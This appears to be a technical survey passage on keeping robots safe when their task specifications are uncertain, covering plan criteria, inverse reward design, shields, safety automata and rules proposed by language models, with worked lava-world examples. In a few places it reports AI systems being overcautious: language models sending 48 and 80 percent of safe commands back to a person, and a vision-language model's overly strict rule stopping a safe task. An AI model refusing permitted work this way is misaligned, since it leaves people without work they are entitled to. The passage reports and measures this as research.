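A prior and a likelihood together give each hypothesis a probability. A planner that uses only the most probable hypothesis can ignore an important prohibition in one that is slightly less probable. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) keeps several hypotheses, written as formulas, and compares four criteria for choosing a plan. A plan scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each one it violates.

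- The *most likely* criterion considers only the most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage* adds up the scores for all the formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* weights each score by the formula's probability.
- The *chance-constrained* criterion applies the same weights, but only to the most probable formulas, adding them one at a time until their total probability reaches 1 − δ.

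Suppose the lava robot assigns probability 0.7 to a task in which lava is harmless and 0.3 to one in which it is forbidden. The detour satisfies both tasks, while the short route across the lava satisfies only the first. Under the most likely criterion, both routes score 1, so any discounting favours the short route. Under minimum regret, the detour scores 1 and the short route scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a discount of 0.95 per step, these scores become 0.663 and 0.326, so the robot takes the detour even though lava is probably harmless under its estimate. It would cross the lava only if the probability that lava is forbidden fell below about 9 percent. A chance constraint with δ = 0.3 would allow the short route, because the first task alone reaches the required probability of 0.7.

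To plan with several formulas, Shah and colleagues combine their automata into one reward machine, whose state records the progress of every formula. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but many combinations are impossible. In one example with two formulas, only 5 of 12 can occur. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) illustrates the approach with a robot that has a fork, a bowl and a plate, and a belief split 0.3 to 0.7 between two specifications. The plan that best fits this belief places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone.

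Sometimes no plan satisfies every formula, and the criteria can then favor opposite plans. In another example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the robot from visiting a location, while a third, with probability 0.8, requires the visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because there are more of them, while minimum regret satisfies the third. A planner that counts hypotheses can therefore let a few improbable prohibitions block the task.

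Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the table-setting task, using 25 formulas inferred from 30 demonstrations. The robot had to put down the dinner plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. This leaves 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated attempts for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the combined machine | Attempts with a violation | Different orders tried |
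|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so a planner that relied on it broke the rules in half its attempts. The true formula ranked fourth, so the planner that used the three most probable formulas did not include it, but still made only 13 errors. Those three formulas together evidently contained enough of the missing rule to protect the robot. A cautious planner can therefore work without the exact task among its hypotheses, but at least one hypothesis must contain the relevant prohibition. If every automaton it considers loops on lava, all four criteria permit the short route.

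Caution also reduced variety. The minimum-regret planner used at most 29 percent of the valid orders. This does no harm when setting a table, where any valid order is as good as another. On a map, however, the valid plan the robot avoids may be the only one available.

### Lava that the designer never saw

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies caution to a reward that a person wrote for one environment and a robot uses in another. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the reward the designer wanted, and calculates how probable each possible reward is, given that the designer chose this one for the original environment. If that environment contained no lava, any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no evidence about what lava is worth.

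Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a test world called Lavaland, a grid with grass, dirt, lava and a target. The designer writes a reward that works well in a training world without lava, and the robot then enters a world that has some. In two of the four versions, the robot has a feature that identifies lava, while in the other two it has only raw observations of the terrain. They report that the robot avoids lava in both cases if it combines the inferred uncertainty with risk-averse planning.

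Being uncertain about the value of entering lava would not be enough to make the robot avoid it. On the small map, suppose charging is worth 1, the discount is 0.95, and entering lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The short route enters lava on the second step, so it returns either 1.717 or −0.088. The average is 0.815, which is more than the detour's 0.663, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the worst case compares −0.088 with 0.663 and takes the detour.

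*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to define the worst case: taking the lowest plausible reward for each state, taking the lowest for a whole trajectory, or comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features. All of them discourage the robot from entering states whose value varies widely between plausible rewards.

Most of the learners described so far fail when a label is missing. The versions that use raw observations can still treat unlabeled terrain as unfamiliar, provided the robot's sensors register a difference. But the method reacts to novelty, so it would avoid an unfamiliar but harmless carpet just as it avoids lava.

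### Penalties away from the demonstrations

A reinforcement learner can be cautious without keeping a list of hypotheses, by lowering the value of anything the demonstrators did not do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm of this kind that is given the task reward and safe demonstrations but no information about the constraints.

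A network estimates the probability φ(s) that state s belongs among the demonstrated states. The agent receives the task reward weighted by φ(s), plus a penalty of log φ(s) weighted by 1 − φ(s). The penalty is close to zero in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. If φ is 0.5 for the lava tile on the small map, the weighted penalty is about −0.35, which is already enough to make the detour better. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above an estimate based on a similar demonstrated state. This limits the value the agent assigns to a shortcut that seems to lead to a high reward later.

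The penalty applies to each step separately, so an agent that strays from familiar states can still improve its return by going back to them. Papadopoulos and Vouros contrast this with methods that evaluate a whole trajectory and may reject it after one unfamiliar step.

SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. The table compares it with SAC, a standard reinforcement learner that ignores the constraints, and VICRL, which infers a distribution over possible constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

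| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5; 49.2 | 5.3; 34.2 | 21.9; 63.0 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8; 392.2 | 27.1; 29.3 | 26.3; 5.5 | 24.3; 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5; 299.3 | −3.8; 70.1 | −14.1; 34.7 | 14.1; 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5; 245.4 | −0.6; 57.2 | −9.1; 55.8 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 percent relative to SAC, but never to zero. On the circling task it also earned more reward than the human demonstrator. On the other three tasks it lost most or all of the reward, and its average reward was negative on two of them. VICRL had lower costs on those two tasks but performed even worse at them.

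The human demonstrators completed all four tasks without any safety violations, and on the pushing task they earned more reward than the unconstrained agent, so safety did not require low rewards. The learners lost reward because they could not tell which unfamiliar states were dangerous, or could not reliably reproduce the safe behaviour.

### Blocked routes and standing still

How much the robot loses by being cautious depends on how much of the new environment is unfamiliar. On the original small map, the whole detour is familiar, so the robot can avoid lava, water and drying tiles without losing anything. If the only route to the charger crosses a drying tile, a strict automaton blocks it, as does rejecting unseen labels by default. A planner that uses Shah and colleagues' posterior after three detours gives the route a 97 percent chance of breaking a rule, so the route's minimum-regret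 score is about −0.94, and the robot stays where it is if standing still scores 0.

Small doubts about individual labels can together stop the robot from acting. Suppose each unfamiliar label has an independent 10 percent chance of being forbidden. A route with k such labels is acceptable with probability 0.9^k and scores 2 × 0.9^k − 1. With six unfamiliar labels the score is just above zero, and with seven it is just below, so the robot stops. A worst-case planner that assigns a large enough penalty to forbidden labels rejects any route with even one unfamiliar label, so it has no acceptable route in a building where every surface is new.

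A designer can loosen the prior, raise the risk limit or reduce the penalties, but each change relaxes caution about both lava and drying tiles, because neither label appears in the demonstrations. Unless a detour reveals the difference between them, someone who already knows it has to specify it.

An unnecessary ban is easier to discover than a missing one. When a robot halts in front of a drying tile, its operator can see which label is causing the problem, and a single successful demonstration across that tile can remove the ban. Discovering a missing lava rule may require the robot to enter the lava. This favours strict automata wherever stopping is safe and someone is available to help, but a car that stops in fast traffic because the road markings are unfamiliar creates a new hazard.

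## Building known prohibitions into the learner

A learner that has seen neither lava nor drying tiles cannot tell which one is dangerous, but the robot's designer can specify that lava is. The rule "never touch lava" labels every trace that contains lava as negative. Of the 488,281 traces with at most eight labels, 400,900 contain lava, as do infinitely many longer ones. Watanabe and colleagues describe a safety property as a potentially infinite set of negative demonstrations. The lava rule covers all seven of the hand-picked failures that a learner from labelled traces needed.

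### From a rule to a safety automaton

Watanabe and colleagues write their rules in safe LTL, a temporal logic restricted to properties that a finite trace can violate. In this logic, "never touch lava" is G ¬l, where G means "at every step". A standard construction turns such a formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces. Swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives the safety automaton, which accepts every trace that has not broken the rule. The safety automaton for the lava world's two prohibitions has the following transitions.

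| State | e | l | w | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dry* | *Dry* | *Broken* | *Wet* | *Dry* | *Dry* |
| *Wet* | *Wet* | *Broken* | *Wet* | *Dry* | *Broken* |
| *Broken* | *Broken* | *Broken* | *Broken* | *Broken* | *Broken* |

Both *Dry* and *Wet* are accepting. Neither rule depends on whether the robot has charged, so the automaton does not record it. A robot that never moves satisfies both rules, so the learner still has to get the goal from the demonstrations.

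### Intersecting after learning

The simpler way to use the safety automaton is post-processing. The learner produces an automaton as usual, without using the rules. The designer then forms the product of the two automata, which accepts a trace only if both do.

When missing transitions are read as loops, the product of the safety automaton and the over-general automaton that heavy merging produced from e⁷c has the live states (*Working*, *Dry*), (*Working*, *Wet*) and (*Done*, *Dry*), plus a sink. These correspond to the four states of the true automaton, and the product accepts exactly the right episodes. The designer supplied everything except the goal, which came from one demonstration. The default for unseen labels is also no longer a dilemma, because looping is safe for lava, which the rule covers, and leaves the robot free to cross a drying tile.

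Post-processing a probabilistic automaton also changes the relative probabilities of permitted traces. The two-state automaton that Watanabe and colleagues learned from five demonstrations gives the charger probability 0.12. In the product, a wet robot may not charge, so the remaining probabilities in the wet state sum to 0.88, and the method divides each by 0.88 to make them sum to 1. The forbidden trace w c now has probability zero, as intended. But w d c, which takes one step from the wet state, becomes 14 percent more probable, and w e e d c, which takes three, becomes 47 percent more probable, while e c does not change. Since Watanabe and colleagues interpret probability as the demonstrator's preference, the correction introduces a spurious preference for staying wet.

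### Merging only states with equal tags

Their alternative applies the rules during learning. It runs the safety automaton along every branch of the initial tree and tags each node with the safety state it reaches. For the traces e c and w d c, the tagged tree is:

```
[start: Dry] --e--> [e: Dry] --c--> [ec: Dry]
[start: Dry] --w--> [w: Wet] --d--> [wd: Dry] --c--> [wdc: Dry]
```

The learner may then merge two states only if they have the same tag. The first two merges from the earlier example are still allowed because [start], [e] and [wd] are all tagged *Dry*. The third merge, which lost the drying rule, is not allowed because it would combine [w] with those states, and [w] has a different tag. The learner therefore keeps the three-state machine that rejects w c. That machine also still rejects the harmless trace w e d c, because tags cannot add a transition missing from the demonstrations.

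The proof that the result never accepts an unsafe trace uses a simulation relation. This relation pairs learned states with safety states so that whenever the learned automaton can move on a label, the safety automaton can make a matching move on that label without breaking a rule. If such a pairing exists, the safety automaton can read any trace the learned automaton accepts without entering *Broken*.

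The tree has this property at the start, because its tags come from running the safety automaton. Merging two states with the same tag preserves it. The safety automaton is deterministic, so edges with the same label lead from these two states to states that also share a tag, and any further merges needed to keep the learned automaton deterministic are therefore allowed too. By induction, the property holds after every merge, however aggressive the merge setting.

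The proof assumes that no demonstration breaks the rules. If a designer writes "never touch water" and a demonstrator supplies w d c, the second node of that branch has no permitted tag. Either the rule or the recording is wrong, and the conflict is visible before merging begins. Post-processing instead returns an automaton that rejects the demonstration, and the designer may not notice.

The guarantee also depends on how one reads missing transitions. Watanabe and colleagues treat them as rejecting. If software that later uses the learned automaton treats them as self-loops, lava again has no effect and the automaton accepts e l e c. Adding an explicit l transition from every live state to a rejecting sink prevents this.

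### How the two methods compare

Watanabe and colleagues tried both methods on the five lava-world demonstrations, using the aggressive merge setting that had previously lost the drying rule. Their version of that rule also allowed the robot to dry off by spending ten consecutive steps on empty tiles, so the safety automaton had to count steps and grew to 12 states and 34 edges.

Post-processing produced an automaton with 13 states and 36 edges, while the tag method produced one with five states. Both automata accepted all five demonstrations, and neither accepted a violation. The average error in the trace probabilities was 1.65 × 10⁻³ for post-processing and 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ for the tag method, which makes the tag method's error about 22 times smaller. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the larger error to the pruning and renormalising.

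They then drew larger samples of demonstrations from the true automaton and used both a light and a very aggressive merge setting. The tag method again produced smaller automata with lower errors, and none of them accepted a violation in any trial. A smaller automaton makes planning faster because its product with the map has fewer states. The tag method itself ran more slowly, according to the later journal article, although Watanabe and colleagues had described it as faster in 2021.

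The difference in error matters little to a designer who cares only about which traces the automaton accepts. Post-processing works with any learner, including one that does not merge states. The tag method is worth the extra time when the planner will use the probabilities.

### Shields

A designer can also leave the learned automaton unchanged and enforce the rules while the robot acts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a logical component that monitors the environment and stops the agent from taking actions that violate formal safety constraints. The shield also works during training, when the agent tries actions whose effects it does not yet know.

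Suppose the agent on the small map follows the over-general automaton, under which the lava route has a value of 0.815. It steps right and tries to enter the lava, but the shield blocks the move. A reinforcement learner that trains with the shield learns that only the detour earns reward. A planner that computed its route in advance stops in front of the lava. If it then treats the blocked tile as a wall and replans, it needs ten steps in total. If the rule had been in the automaton, the planner would have taken the detour from the start and needed only eight.

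A shield has to look further ahead than an automaton does. When there is ice in front of the lava, as in the earlier example, blocking the final move is useless, so the shield must block the step onto the ice. This requires knowing how the robot moves. Shielding also keeps the task separate from the robot's abilities. The rule remains "never touch lava", and a robot with better grip gets a more permissive shield.

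Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing methods usually assume the transition probabilities are known, though designers seldom know them. Their method estimates these probabilities from samples and checks whether the rule holds with a required probability even in the worst case consistent with the estimates. They prove that the shield admits all policies that are safe in this sense and no others. The guarantee holds for the real environment with high confidence, and the agent recovers more of its return as the number of samples grows.

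The required probability affects what a shield allows in the original lava world, where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. Taking one step along the row above a strip of lava carries a risk of 3.1 percent, and taking two carries 6.2 percent. A shield with a 5 percent limit would allow one step but not two.

### Where the rules come from

All of these methods need someone to write down the rules. Safety engineers can derive them from possible accidents rather than from successful demonstrations. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses one such procedure, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts define the system, including its human operators, and look for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that could lead to a hazardous state. They then work out what could cause each one and derive constraints to prevent it. The method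 also covers accidents caused by bad interactions between components that each work correctly. For the lava robot, analysts would list "docks with the charger while wet" as an unsafe control action even if no demonstrator had ever gone near water.

Prohibitions can also come from published standards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of hazard templates that draws on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. Each template lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. A language model examines each command for hazards, and a fixed procedure matches them to templates. If the model finds a hazard that has no template, the system does not proceed until a person writes one. During execution, a monitor stops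 the robot at any violation and rejects every later action, which makes the halt a sink state.

On a benchmark that included 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands, this system authorised none of the unsafe ones and 92.8 percent of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands or plans against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 percent of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the commands directly, authorised no unsafe ones but sent 48 and 80 percent of the safe ones back to a person. Obi and colleagues produced both the templates and the benchmark, so the system may not block every unsafe command when other people choose the hazards. The refusal mechanism also works only if the language model detects the hazard.

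Some rules depend on the user or the moment. *From Words to Safety* (2025) argues that these are hard for designers to anticipate, but that people without technical training can easily state them in ordinary language while the robot is running.

### Rules proposed by models

A language or vision-language model might save people the work of listing hazards, since it already has common knowledge, such as that lava is dangerous. An earlier section described using such models to label single traces. Here the model would propose a rule that applies to every trace, including those nobody thinks to ask about.

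*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, such as a stove left on after cooking. Before planning, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 65.7 percent of the annotated safety conditions and GPT-4o named 53.3 percent. When given the conditions, they satisfied 92.2 and 91.2 percent, respectively, of those that applied. The models were thus much better at following safety rules than at identifying them. Asking GPT-4o to list the risks first also reduced its task success from 81.3 to 53.8 percent.

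Both models are now well behind the frontier, but *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (April 2026) found a similar gap in a broader test of 23 models as robot planners. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 percent of tasks, yet its plans were dangerous on 28.3 percent. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71 to 81 percent on safety awareness, while open-source reasoning models and proprietary models without reasoning scored below 57 percent. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because they planned better. They were little better at avoiding danger.

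Models do better when they have a view of the place where the rules apply. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot a vision-language model that uses the camera image to propose rules, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. A run-time filter then adjusts the robot's movements to follow these rules. The table shows results from 60 simulated trials per method, half of which directed the robot towards a violation.

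| Source of the rules | Violations prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules, supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, on the spot | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Language model, before deployment | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The model that wrote its rules before deployment did not know where the robot would be working, so it wrote generic ones, such as avoiding hazard indicators, which worked only in obvious cases. The gap therefore measures the value of seeing the scene, not a general failure of written rules, as the first row shows. Proposing rules on the spot can be too slow. The model took about four seconds per image, and in some failures it identified the hazard only after the robot had reached it.

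*AIR* (2026) reports that rules written by GPT-5 detected more than 80 percent of incidents in every setting tested, including coding agents and robots. GPT-5 had received examples of risky tasks from the same data set, so the figure is weak evidence of how well its rules would detect hazards that nobody had pointed out. Some of the rules were too specific to those examples and others were too abstract to apply, and *AIR* concludes that people need to check them.

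A large library of correct rules creates a further problem, because most of them are irrelevant in any given room. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space*, trained a small model to select from 93 rules for tabletop tasks. In 150 new situations, it found 37.5 percent of the rules that applied, and 40.2 percent of its selections were correct. It chose exactly the right set in four of the 150. Choosing rules by similarity of wording did worse, finding 24.3 percent of the rules that applied, with 26.1 percent of selections correct.

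A second model then checked the plan and restored missing rules. Three fine-tuned versions of this model recovered about 98 percent of the missing rules in 30 new scenes, but their complete corrections matched the expected ones in only 35 to 67 percent of cases. In a separate test that started without any training on the scenes, people judged 30 percent of the final plans both safe and complete at the start. That share fell to 20 percent before reaching 50 percent after the system had learned from 40 scenes. Each stage had only ten scenes, so the trend is uncertain.

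### What the guarantee covers

The tag method's proof covers only the stated rules. If the designer of the lava robot states only the lava rule, every node in the tree for e c and w d c gets the same tag, "no lava so far". The learner then performs the third merge, and the resulting automaton is provably safe with respect to lava but still accepts w c.

A formula can also differ from the rule its author intended. In a cocktail-making task, Watanabe and colleagues wanted a robot to pour a third liquor only after two others. Their printed formula forbids pouring the first two on the step immediately after the third, so a trace in which the robot pours only the third liquor satisfies it. An automaton built from this formula would enforce it but could still allow the wrong order.

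A rule also cannot refer to something that has no label. "Never touch wet paint" cannot be written in the lava-world alphabet, because a painted tile produces the label e. Vision-language models partly solve this problem, since they can introduce a new category, such as the gap between two traffic cones, when it appears in an image. But a person or system still has to recognise the hazard in the image.

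Even with the right rule and the right label, the proof concerns traces, and a trace is only as accurate as the sensors that produce it. Optimisation makes a detector's misses more dangerous than its error rate alone would imply, because a planner searching for the shortest route will take a shortcut that wrongly looks clear. Suppose a detector misses each lava tile with probability 5 percent. On the small map, the short route then looks clear one time in twenty, and the planner takes it. On a larger map where ten lava tiles each block a different shortcut, at least one shortcut looks clear 40 percent of the time if the errors are independent.

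Ravichandran and colleagues measured such errors in 30 laboratory trials with a four-legged robot. The robot succeeded in 86.6 percent of them, compared with 95 percent in simulation. Mistakes in locating or recognising objects caused more failures than wrong rules did. In one trial, the model generated an overly strict rule that stopped the robot from completing a safe task.

Rules that are too strict or incompatible with the map can make the task impossible. Suppose lava also covers the middle of the top row on the small map. Every route to the charger now breaks the rule, so the product of map and automaton contains no reachable accepting pair. The planner of Watanabe and colleagues assigns such a starting position an infinite cost, so the operator learns of the problem before the robot moves and can clear a path or reconsider the rule. With only a shield and an over-general automaton,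 the planner would still return a four-step route, and the operator would find out only when the robot stopped in front of the lava.
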